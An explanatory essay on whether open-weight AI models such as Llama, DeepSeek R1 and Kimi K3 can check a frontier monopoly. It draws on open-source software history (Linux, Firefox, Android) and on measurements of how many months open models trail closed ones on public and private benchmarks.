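# Open-weight AI models as a check on a frontier monopoly

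## What open weights are and how they might check a monopoly

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its developer publishes the weights, the billions or trillions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model answers a question. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are open-weight models. The weights of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on machines that the developer or a licensed host controls, and outsiders can only send requests and receive answers. The most capable released models, which make up the public frontier, are closed, and the best open models trail them by some months.

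Many people in industry and policy hope that open-weight models will prevent a frontier monopoly, in which one company, one state or a very small group alone controls the most capable AI. This reasoning, referred to here as the counterweight argument, starts from what a developer gives away and what it keeps when it publishes a model's weights.

### What a developer gives away

People often call these models "open source", but most are not. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has one for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that the developer cannot share may stay private if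 the developer describes it fully. Few companies release that much. Some also attach conditions to the weights. Meta's licence for its first LLaMA model, for example, ruled out commercial reuse (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*).

Someone who holds a model's weights has a finished model but not the means to make the next one. Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, explains why this surprised him in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026. When he and others objected in 2016 to OpenAI's plan to be open, they assumed that AI would consist of clever algorithms and that anyone with a copy could become a frontier laboratory. Progress turned out to depend on enormous training runs, and people who download a model today can "use it but not improve upon it". That is slightly overstated, since they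 can fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular task, but they cannot push the frontier forward that way.

People who hold a model's weights can still do a lot with it. The fullest official account is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. ("Dual-use" refers to large general-purpose models that could also do well at dangerous tasks, such as designing weapons or attacking computer networks.) Holders can run the model on their own or rented machines, so a hospital, for example, need not send patients' data to the developer. They can adapt the model, for instance to a language the developer neglected, but they can also remove its safeguards. They can keep the model and pass it on to others.

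A developer that releases a model's weights loses control over the model. It cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The developer also cannot monitor what people do with the model or cut off a user who abuses it. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. CSET, a centre for research on technology and security at Georgetown University, raised this point about flaws in a base model, which is the product of the first and most expensive training run. Those flaws pass into everything that others build on the model.

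NTIA added a qualification, more important now than it was then, that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where there is an operator to receive a legal demand to take a model down. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a September 2026 overview by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, describes it as impractical to run locally. At one byte per weight it would fill 2.8 terabytes, nearly ninety times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Anyone may keep a copy of such a model on disk, but most people will use it through a host, a company that runs it on its own machines and sells access, and governments can put pressure on hosts.

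### From GPT-2 to Llama 3.1

Researchers once routinely shared weights, and OpenAI did so with its first GPT model in 2018. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of the successor, GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and published only a small version with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, that November. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and keeping weights closed became increasingly common. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers whom it approved case by case. Soon afterwards, CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Senator Hawley's office complained in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* that the full model was available to "anyone, anywhere in the world" within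 days of the announcement. Meta still published Llama 2 later that year, under a licence with restrictions, and in July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 with a public defence of open models by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

### Three kinds of monopoly

Zuckerberg's case was about the concentration of power, and a frontier monopoly can concentrate power in three quite different ways.

If one company had a monopoly on frontier models, it could decide what they cost, who may buy them and what buyers may do with them. An open-weight model acts as a second supplier. It has to be good enough for the buyer's job at a price that makes switching worthwhile, even if it isn't the best model available.

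One state may control access to the leading models. A government with the leading companies in its jurisdiction can order them to cut off foreigners or some of its own citizens. It cannot recall open weights that people elsewhere have already downloaded, and in this case that matters more than the quality of the models. But downloaded models become outdated, so people who want to stay independent of that government need a continuing supply of new ones from producers it cannot command.

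A company or government might use a capability that nobody else has to break into networks that no one can defend, or to speed up its own AI research until rivals cannot catch up. It could do this without selling anything or even releasing the model, which may belong to the internal frontier, the set of models that developers have trained but not released. Cheaper alternatives do nothing to prevent this. Others would need a comparable capability at about the same time.

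### Who has made the argument

Most advocates of open weights have seen them as a check on the dominant seller. In a 2024 post quoted by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number" of companies. RedMonk counts his company, Meta, among the firms whose advertising profits can pay for models they give away.

A 2024 essay from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, makes the argument in its most political form. It treats the decentralisation of AI power as a policy goal in its own right, comparable to antitrust. It argues that open models give small entrants a business, because training a new model is prohibitively expensive but developing an existing one further is much cheaper. It also warns that if governments license AI developers in the name of safety, they may leave the field to the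 few companies that can get a licence.

CSET, writing before NTIA finished its work, was more guarded. It agreed that opening a model spreads control over its use to whoever holds a copy. But only a few companies can build capable base models, they keep most of the know-how, and everyone who builds on their releases may strengthen their position. CSET left open whether only those companies would stay at the frontier, since open models might close the gap if ever larger training runs brought diminishing returns.

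Alexander writes that an open-weight model is the only kind that can truly belong to its user, and that if AI becomes central to the economy, owning one could separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs".

NTIA examined the economics in more depth than the others did, in its chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research*. An AI model is an information good, like a television show, because the first copy costs a great deal (NTIA cited around $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4) and further copies cost little. In such markets the successful company spends its earnings on a better product, drives out competitors and earns more still. The cost of computing power reinforces this cycle. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the planned national computing resource for American researchers was to receive $2.6 billion over six years. Publishing weights changes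 none of these costs, so NTIA judged open weights "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry".

NTIA expected the gains to be among firms that build products on top of models. Open weights spare these firms the cost of developing a model, and protect them from a supplier that might cut them off once they became competitors. NTIA also warned that having many models on offer could be falsely reassuring if a few companies still control most of the computing power and skilled staff. The summary at the front of its report credits open models with decentralising control of the AI market, but the chapter supports that only for the market in applications.

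President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked for the report, and NTIA drew on 332 public comments. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, because the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Instead, the government should collect evidence, evaluate it against set thresholds and be ready to act. One thing to track was how long a capability took to reach an open model after it appeared in a leading closed one. NTIA conceded that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and that proof of danger might come only after a dangerous model had been released. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

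### Five claims

An advocate needs five claims to argue that because anyone can download a model, nobody can hold a frontier monopoly. Each claim has a main objection.

1. Open models arrive soon after closed ones. Alexander puts the distance at about six months and expects it to last. The objection is that this is a record of what companies have so far chosen to spend and publish, and that its size depends on the test: RedMonk found Kimi K3 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one broad index but only tenth on another that covers practical tasks.

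2. They come from several producers who do not depend on the leader. A single generous company could change its mind, as Meta did in 2026 when it kept its Muse Spark model closed. Against this claim, critics point out that few firms anywhere can pay for a base model, that the strongest open ones now come almost entirely from China, and that some of their makers stand accused of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, which would tie the followers to the leader.

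3. Those who need them can lawfully obtain and run them. A restrictive licence, a government ban or the price of the hardware can each defeat this. Moonshot attached tighter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, and in July 2026 White House officials floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models.

4. A model some months behind is enough to limit what the leader can do. RedMonk's reasoning supports this for ordinary work: what counts is whether a model passes the threshold of usefulness, and open models have passed it. In a contest, however, the second-best model may be worth little, and a leader can spend its months of advantage on lengthening them.

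5. All this still holds at the most dangerous levels of capability. These are the levels at which developers and governments have the strongest reasons to withhold weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would allow open release only after a developer has shown that a model is safe, because nobody can undo a release and users can remove the safeguards at little cost. Anthropic, according to Alexander, supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Chatham House's answer is that most of these fears are exaggerated and that the large companies profit from them.

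How much of this an advocate has to prove depends on the kind of monopoly. Against a dominant seller of office assistants or coding tools, the first four claims are enough, even in a weak form, since a year's lag may not matter to a firm that uses AI to sort invoices. Against a state that controls access, the argument depends almost entirely on the second and third claims, that someone outside the state's reach keeps producing models and that people can legally run them. Against an actor with an exclusive capability, all five claims must hold, and the lag has to be short relative to the pace of an attack or a research race.

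Alexander finds the lag reassuring because, if open models became dangerous, the developers of closed ones would have had six months to give warning and prepare defences. His argument requires six months to be long enough to change the outcome, but the fourth claim requires that a lead of the same length give its owner no decisive advantage. These can both be true for different capabilities, since a buyer of chatbots can wait half a year and a bank under attack cannot. They are hard to reconcile for the same capability, because a company that can use a six-month lead to prepare everyone's defences can also use it for itself.

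## Linux, Firefox and Android: what open-source software did to earlier monopolies

Zuckerberg's 2024 defence of open models began with the history of Linux, the free operating system that replaced the closed versions of Unix. Linux is the best precedent for the argument that open models can check a monopoly, but open-source software has a mixed record overall. Linux took over servers and supercomputers but not the desktop. Firefox broke Microsoft's hold on the web, but Google's Chrome then became the dominant browser. Android put open code on most of the world's phones, while Google kept control of the app store and services that made them useful.

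### Linux against Unix and Windows

In the early 1990s Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others each sold their own version of Unix, usually with their expensive machines. Linux, which the Finnish student Linus Torvalds began in 1991, worked much like Unix, cost nothing and ran on ordinary PC hardware. Companies that made their money from computers or services, such as IBM, paid programmers to improve it.

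Supercomputers changed most completely. In the late 1990s nearly every machine on the TOP500, a list of the fastest in the world, ran Unix. Linux passed half of the list around 2004 and has run all 500 machines since November 2017. Around 2000 Linux had roughly a quarter of new server installations and Windows about four in ten, while a recent estimate gives Linux 63% of servers. On desktops and laptops Linux grew only from about 1% around 2010 to 3% in June 2026, when Windows had 62%. (That count could not identify the system on 19% of machines, so Linux may have somewhat more.)

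Linux hurt the competing Unix vendors much more than it hurt Microsoft, which had the monopoly. The economist Jennifer Kuan offered an explanation in 1999. Open development tends to prevail when the customers who would pay most for a program are programmers, because they can improve a free version to suit themselves. When they aren't programmers, as with word processors and spreadsheets, a company that sells a finished product has the advantage. Programmers run servers and supercomputers, but not most office computers.

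### When a free rival displaces a paid one

*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) formally analyses whether a free system that learns faster from its users must eventually displace a paid system that starts out ahead. A "mixed duopoly" is a market with two suppliers, only one of which seeks profit.

In their model, a new group of users arrives in each period, and each user either buys Windows or downloads Linux. A system's installed base is everyone who chose it earlier, but old choices lose their effect at a rate d. Even if every new user chose Windows, its installed base would level off at 1/d groups, or ten groups when d is 0.1.

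A larger installed base makes a system more valuable to the next buyer. More users report faults, and more companies write programs and build hardware for it. Linux users can also repair the code themselves, so the model counts each of them s times, with s greater than 1. If W is the installed base of Windows and L that of Linux, the relative position of the two systems is

y = W − sL

The higher y is, the more buyers value Windows over Linux. At some value of y, buyers value the two equally, and below it nobody will pay for Windows.

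Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat conclude that Microsoft would lose the market to Linux if it priced Windows only to maximize today's profit. In their model, it would charge half of what the keenest buyer would pay, so half of new users would buy Windows and the other half would download Linux. Each Linux user adds more to the value of Linux than each Windows user adds to the value of Windows. Suppose each adds twice as much, and the market tips toward whichever system has gained more value from its users. Linux would then win even if the two systems had the same number of users.

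If Microsoft plans ahead, it charges less now, because each newcomer it wins strengthens Windows rather than Linux. Linux has no owner to plan a response. To stay ahead in the example, Microsoft has to win more than two-thirds of the newcomers, and if s were 9 it would have to win more than nine-tenths. It can always do so, since almost everyone will take the better system if its price is close enough to zero. This leads to the paper's main result, that Windows can stay ahead permanently however fast Linux learns.

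The equations also imply that as s rises, the price Microsoft can charge falls towards zero, and its profit falls too. This matters more for open models than the survival of Windows, because a free rival can take away most of a monopoly's value even if it fails to displace the monopolist.

Windows does have to leave the market under some conditions. If d is very large, past sales fade so quickly that even giving Windows away to every newcomer could not keep y above the tipping point, however fast or slowly Linux learns. A fixed cost of development also makes exit more likely, because a company pricing near zero may be unable to cover it. A bloc of buyers committed to Linux can also force Windows out, since no price will win them back. With s at 2 and the tipping point at zero, the bloc has to be more than a third of the newcomers, all of them people who would otherwise have bought Windows.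 With s at 9, a tenth is enough.

Governments are the obvious candidates for such a bloc. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat compared 22 countries and found that Linux sold better relative to Windows in the ten where public bodies promoted open-source software. The sample is small, and governments may have promoted Linux where it was already popular. The authors also warn that such a policy can leave people worse off if the free system is the inferior one. Splitting users between two systems can also do harm, because software companies then divide their effort.

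The model also leaves out IBM and the other companies that backed Linux for their own reasons. This matters less for the desktop, where Windows kept its lead, as predicted.

### Firefox against Internet Explorer

Microsoft shipped its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, and by the early 2000s about 95% of web users had it. After beating its rival Netscape, Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006. Netscape had published its browser's code in 1998, and the Mozilla project, which grew out of that code, released Firefox in November 2004.

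| Month | Microsoft (Internet Explorer, later Edge) | Firefox | Google Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 65% | 27% | 1% |
| January 2010 | 55% | 32% | 6% |
| January 2012 | 37% | 25% | 28% |
| January 2014 | 25% | 20% | 47% |
| January 2016 | 16% | 16% | 58% |
| October 2019 | 9% | 9% | 69% |
| September 2026 | 15% | 6% | 66% |

Firefox deserves credit for the first stage of Internet Explorer's decline. Internet Explorer had already lost about thirty percentage points of market share when Google had only just launched Chrome, in September 2008. Regulators helped later by requiring Microsoft to offer Windows users in Europe a choice of browsers from March 2010, but Firefox was close to its peak by then.

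Chrome later took users from both Internet Explorer and Firefox. Google could advertise it on the most visited page on the web and pay a large staff to improve it. Most of Chrome's code comes from Chromium, an open-source project that Google runs, and other companies found it cheaper to adopt Chromium than to maintain their own browser engines. Opera switched in 2013 and Microsoft's Edge in 2020. In September 2026 Chrome, Edge and Opera together had 82% of desktop browsing.

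Anyone may copy and change Chromium, but Google's engineers do most of the work and make most of the decisions. Starting in 2024, Google removed the interface that the strongest ad blockers depended on. Makers of other Chromium browsers could either accept the change or maintain the old code themselves, which takes more work with every update from Google. Mozilla has its own browser engine, but in most years most of its income has come from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Firefox is therefore a weak check on Google, as any open alternative would be if it depended on the market leader for most of its income.

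### Android and the European case

Google publishes the core of Android, including a version of the Linux kernel, as open-source code. Phone makers adopted it quickly because it was free and they could modify it. Android ran on 75% of the smartphones shipped in the first quarter of 2013, 85% of those sold in 2016 and between 72% and 79% in each quarter of 2025, though these estimates come from different firms. Microsoft's phone system, which had 3% in early 2013, disappeared.

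Buyers also expect the Play Store, Google's app shop, which is not open source. According to *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the final judgment in the case, a manufacturer that wanted the Play Store had to install Google's search app and Chrome browser. To get the Play Store and the search app, it also had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved. Google shared advertising revenue with some manufacturers and mobile networks if they did not pre-install a rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

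Of Google's terms, the ban on unapproved versions of Android did the most to limit what manufacturers could do with the open code. A manufacturer could legally download and modify Android, but if it sold even one phone running an unapproved version, it risked losing the Play Store on all its others. Amazon could put Fire OS, its own modified Android, on tablets it sold itself, but the European Commission found that Google's terms had kept several large manufacturers from making Fire OS devices.

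According to PPC Land's *Google loses €4.1 billion Android fine as EU court dismisses appeal*, the Commission opened its investigation in April 2015 and fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 for abusing its dominant position. In September 2022 the EU's General Court rejected the part of the Commission's case about revenue-sharing agreements and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 2 July 2026. It accepted that people tend to stay with whatever app comes installed, and that the ban on unapproved versions of Android tended to shrink the market for them and so strengthened Google's position. The case lasted eleven years, and Android phones had Google's apps on them throughout.

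In 2019 the United States restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, and Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could keep using Android's open code, which no one could take back, but outside China few people wanted a phone without the Play Store. It wrote its own system, HarmonyOS NEXT, and began selling phones with it in November 2024. Those phones made up 3% to 5% of world sales in each quarter of 2025. In China, where buyers had never relied on the Play Store, Huawei was the best-selling brand early that year. The open code kept Huawei in business while it built a replacement, but the US government could still cut off what Google had kept closed.

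### Who earned the money

An open-source licence lets anyone sell a service based on the code, and the large cloud companies were better placed to do so than most of the people who wrote it. Elastic, for example, developed Elasticsearch, a program that companies use to search their own data, and published it under a permissive licence. In 2015 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began to offer Elasticsearch as a service that it installed, maintained and billed by the hour. Customers who already rented storage and computing from AWS could add it in minutes, and AWS owed Elastic nothing. Stricter "copyleft" licences require a company that distributes a modified program to publish its changes, but under most of these licences the requirement does not apply to a cloud provider, because it runs the program on its own machines and does not distribute copies.

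Several developers changed their terms in response. In October 2018 the database company MongoDB introduced a licence requiring anyone who sells its database as a service to publish the code of the whole system that runs the service. Three months later AWS released its own database that accepts MongoDB's commands. Elastic adopted similar terms in January 2021, and AWS continued the last freely licensed version under the name OpenSearch. When Redis, which makes software for very fast data storage, tightened its licence in March 2024, the Linux Foundation announced a freely licensed continuation called Valkey within days, with support from AWS, Google and Oracle.

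The Open Source Initiative refused to recognise MongoDB's licence as open source. Elastic and Redis have since added a licence that the Initiative approves as an option. All three companies survived, and the cloud providers kept their customers. MongoDB did best of the three, mainly because it built its own cloud service, which now brings in most of its revenue.

Users gained far more than either group, though no one knows how much. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, gives the best-known estimate. Because the software's price is zero, they estimated what it would cost to replace. They used data on the open-source code inside companies' products and scans of nearly nine million websites. For each widely used package, they counted the lines of code, estimated the hours needed to write it and multiplied by programmers' wages around the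 world. Writing every package once would cost about $4.2 billion. If each company had to write the packages it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion. That larger figure ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion depending on the assumptions, according to *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a summary of the work.

The estimate in the trillions rests on the unlikely assumption that each company would write its own replacement if open-source software vanished. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that most companies would buy a substitute instead. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou tested that alternative in an appendix, assuming that one firm would rebuild each package and charge for it, and got $177 million. Neither figure measures market power, and the headline figure is much too high as a forecast of what companies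 would spend. The appendix figure looks too low, since it is less than the cost of writing the code even once.

### From code to weights

The case for treating open weights like open-source code rests on users improving the product after release. When a fault in Linux annoys thousands of people, one of them can repair it, and the repair goes into the version that everyone uses. But a small share of developers does most of the work. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou found that about 5% of open-source developers, some 3,000 people, produced over nine-tenths of the value they measured. An earlier study of Apache, the leading open-source web server, recommended that no more than 15 people control what goes into the code. Still, outsiders could join them, and a programmer with an ordinary computer could improve the product itself.

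Nobody can do the same for a base model, because thousands of separately fine-tuned copies cannot replace the training run needed for a better base model. In the terms of the Linux model, s may be below 1, because a company that runs a closed model can see how people use it and train the next version on what it learns, while someone who downloads weights need not send anything back. With s at one half and the tipping point at zero, the incumbent stays ahead as long as it wins more than a third of newcomers, even without careful pricing. Developers of open models that run their own chat services recover some of this learning, but only from the users of those services.

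Collaboration does flourish in the software around the weights. In a 2026 essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, its founder Tim O'Reilly argues that licences alone do not explain the success of open-source software. Apache succeeded, he says, because it was a small program that anyone could extend without permission. OpenOffice, a free rival to Microsoft Office, had a suitable licence but was built as one large block and never attracted much of a community. O'Reilly sees the AI equivalent of Apache's extensible design in the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory. His colleague Addy Osmani reports that almost nobody he works with changes weights, but that they rewrite the harness constantly. If the connections between the parts stay open, customers can replace one model with another, and a dominant seller loses much of the kind of advantage that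 Microsoft had in its installed base.

That makes the market easier to enter for a company that already has a good model, but it doesn't supply the model. Linux spreads the cost of development among many volunteers and companies, whereas a single developer has to fund each new open-weight base model. RedMonk calls open weights, like open source before them, "a tactic, not a business model", and quotes the head of AWS, Matt Garman, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A developer whose model other companies can host for profit has the same grievance as Elastic, and Moonshot's tighter terms for Kimi K3 resemble Elastic's response. Moonshot's terms have a weaker legal basis, however, because open-source licences depend on copyright, and RedMonk points out that it is unsettled whether copyright applies to weights at all.

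Open-source software also gained ground slowly in the earlier contests, which is another reason for caution. Linux took about 25 years to run every supercomputer on the TOP500 list, and Internet Explorer still had about half of desktop browsing six years after Firefox appeared. The delay was tolerable because customers only paid too much or used a poor browser in the meantime. None of these cases involved a capability that its owner could use within months to shut out everyone else.

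When Elastic and Redis changed their open-source licences, other programmers continued developing the last free version. Holders of model weights lack this remedy, so when Meta kept Muse Spark closed, people with a copy of Llama needed another company willing to pay for a successor.

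## From Llama 3.1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro: how far open models trail

When Meta kept Muse Spark closed, other companies were already funding successors to Llama. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai released a series of strong open-weight models in 2025 and 2026, and Amazon released one called Ergo in December 2026. The counterweight argument depends on such models arriving soon after closed ones. The best have arrived two to six months later on most measures, but closer to nine months later on tests with secret questions. No public measure covers models that companies have not released.

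### How to compute a lag

A lag compares models from different years, so it needs one scale that fits all of them. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough, because within a few years, or even months, the leading models score close to the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a way around this, which is to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, builds its Progress Index with a method of this kind from educational testing, called item response theory. In the simplest version, a model with ability a that takes a test of difficulty b can expect the score

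score = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty gets half the questions right. Suppose an old model scored 90% on an easy test and a new one scored 40% on a hard test, and results from models that took both tests show that the hard one is 5 units harder. The old model's ability is then 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty. The new model's ability is 0.4 units below the hard test's difficulty, which puts it 4.6 units above the easy test's. The new model is therefore 2.4 units more able, though the two never took the same test.

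Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index to date the lag of each major open release. If D is the day a developer publishes a model's weights, and T is the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score, then

lag = D − T

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

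| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag on the day the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. The measured lag can change with the index used to match the models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated Llama 3.1 405B on a par with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 20 June. Counting from that date would cut the lag to 33 days.

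Every figure in the table is a low point, because the lag grows by a day for each day that passes without a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Sampling ordinary days will therefore give a longer lag than looking only at release days.

The score gap can grow while the lag stays the same. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points. If Fable 5.2 had scored 400, the gap would have been 63 points, but Kimi's lag would still have been 93 days, because a closed model first reached 337 on 1 September. A large gain by the leading model lengthens the lag only later, if open developers take longer than usual to match it.

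When closed developers don't improve on their best models, the score gap stays the same or shrinks while the lag in days grows. Llama 3.1 closed the gap on Epoch's index in the summer of 2024, and the gap stayed closed until that September, when OpenAI released o1-mini and reopened it in a day.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, ran the same lag calculation on the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis product, whose tests change from version to version. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier, with a score of 51. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60. "3.4 months behind" was true of GLM-5.2's own level of ability, and says little about how long an open model would need to reach 60.

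### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch has published two estimates of how far open-weight models lag on this index, using different methods.

Epoch's October 2025 estimate covers the period from January 2023. Epoch tracked the best closed and best open scores over time and measured how much later open models reached each score level. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch's headline gave as three, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, and Epoch counted its score of 125 as a match for GPT-4's 126 because the difference was within the noise.

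For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch redrew its set of benchmark scores at random many times, with some scores repeated and others left out, and refitted the index each time. If the open model beat an earlier closed leader in at least 5% of these reruns, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months, and the average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

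The 5% rule favors open models. An open model that is probably worse than a closed one still counts as matching it if the data cannot rule out a tie, and ties are harder to rule out when a model has few test results. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

That choice also explains why four months and 8 points do not seem to fit together. Since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year. In four months it rises

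14 × 4/12 = 4.7 points

and to rise 8 points it needs

8/14 × 12 = 6.9 months

OpenAI's own releases point to a similar result. GPT-5.5 also scores eight points above GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later. The generous rule leaves out about 3 of the 8 points by which an open model trails. Under the strict rule, a six-month lag corresponds to 7 points, which is close to the measured gap. The two would not match exactly in any case, because the frontier rises in jumps. Four months is best read as the shortest average lag consistent with Epoch's data.

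The two estimates are weak evidence that the lag grew, although Epoch described the 2026 lag as slightly larger than the earlier one. One estimate averages over score levels and the other over days, and four months is well within the earlier interval. The scale also changed, because Epoch refits the index as results come in. OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the 2025 edition and about 3 points below in the 2026 edition.

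The gap also depends on how recently someone has released a strong open model. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that is a little over four months, this time without any allowance for noise.

### Secret tests and public ones

Once a benchmark's questions are on the web, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model can then answer from memory. Developers can also raise a score without any leak by training a model on tasks that closely resemble the test. Both make a model look better on public benchmarks than it is. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep secret, and thinks the likely reason is that open-model developers push harder for public scores.

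Results from 17 benchmarks up to the spring of 2026 can be used to measure the lag as the time between the first closed model reaching a score level and the first open model reaching it. The levels are usually five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several new levels on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 reached them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each level. Open models were recently four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. In both groups, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* also found that the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024.

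The estimate of eight to ten months may be too high. Some "private" benchmarks are only partly private, and the known leaks favour closed models. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and testers have had to send the semi-secret ARC-AGI puzzles to closed models through the developers' own services. Testers who want to protect their questions also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosts, where a faulty set-up can lower a score unnoticed. But the estimate could also be too low, because developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, including private ones, and the big closed companies have more paying customers and can learn from their everyday use what else needs fixing. The lag in ordinary work could therefore be longer than on any test.

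The Intelligence Index is a cleaner check because Artificial Analysis rescores the same models when it changes the tests. The April 2026 scores come from *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the June scores come from the announcement of version 4.1 of the index, which introduced new tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Model | April 2026 | June 2026, version 4.1 |
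|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 60 | 55 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 54 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 52 | 44 |

These models had not changed, but on harder tests GPT-5.5 scored 5 points lower and Kimi K2.6 scored 11 points lower. GPT-5.5's lead doubled from 6 points to 12, and DeepSeek's model overtook Kimi K2.6.

Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 in July. On 1 September, Mozilla found the best open model still three points behind the leader. Meanwhile, Artificial Analysis kept adding private tests to its index. In version 4.3, it raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45% to make the index harder to game, it explained in a post archived by the newsletter The Code. On version 5, released in October with most of its weight on private tests, the best open model trailed the best closed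 one by 12 points.

Some of that increase comes from new closed models, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in the meantime. But the June rescoring suggests that the tests caused much of it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one private test in version 5, AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 unpublished tasks in simulated versions of office programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. A model that breaks a rule during a task scores zero on it, however much of the task it completed. Such a test is hard to prepare for by studying published examples.

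The methodology may be biased against open models. AA-Briefcase, one of the most heavily weighted tests in version 5 at 15%, has other AI models grade simulated weeks of office work. Artificial Analysis uses three graders to keep a grader from favouring work by its own family of models, but all three are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If they prefer work that resembles their own, open models lose points.

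### Which tests, and from which years

Even without leaks, the choice of tests can change a lag by months. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, is an extreme case. On version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found it 9.8 months behind, level with Claude 3 Opus. On the October 2025 edition of Epoch's index, the first closed models to score higher were o1-mini and o1-preview, which came out only three and a half months before it. Much of the difference comes from the age of the tests. Version 4.1 uses tests hard enough for 2026 models, and models from 2023 and 2024 score so low on them that their order is partly luck.

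Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, avoid this by not using a single scale. They argue that each benchmark belongs to the era whose models it was meant to tell apart, and they distinguish three eras. The early scaling era, from 2022 to 2024, used school mathematics and short programming exercises as tests. The reasoning era, from late 2024, used competition mathematics and doctoral-level questions. In the agentic era, from 2025, models write software, search the web and operate a computer over many steps. For each era they chose a few typical benchmarks, scaled the results so that the best score on each was 100, and averaged them.

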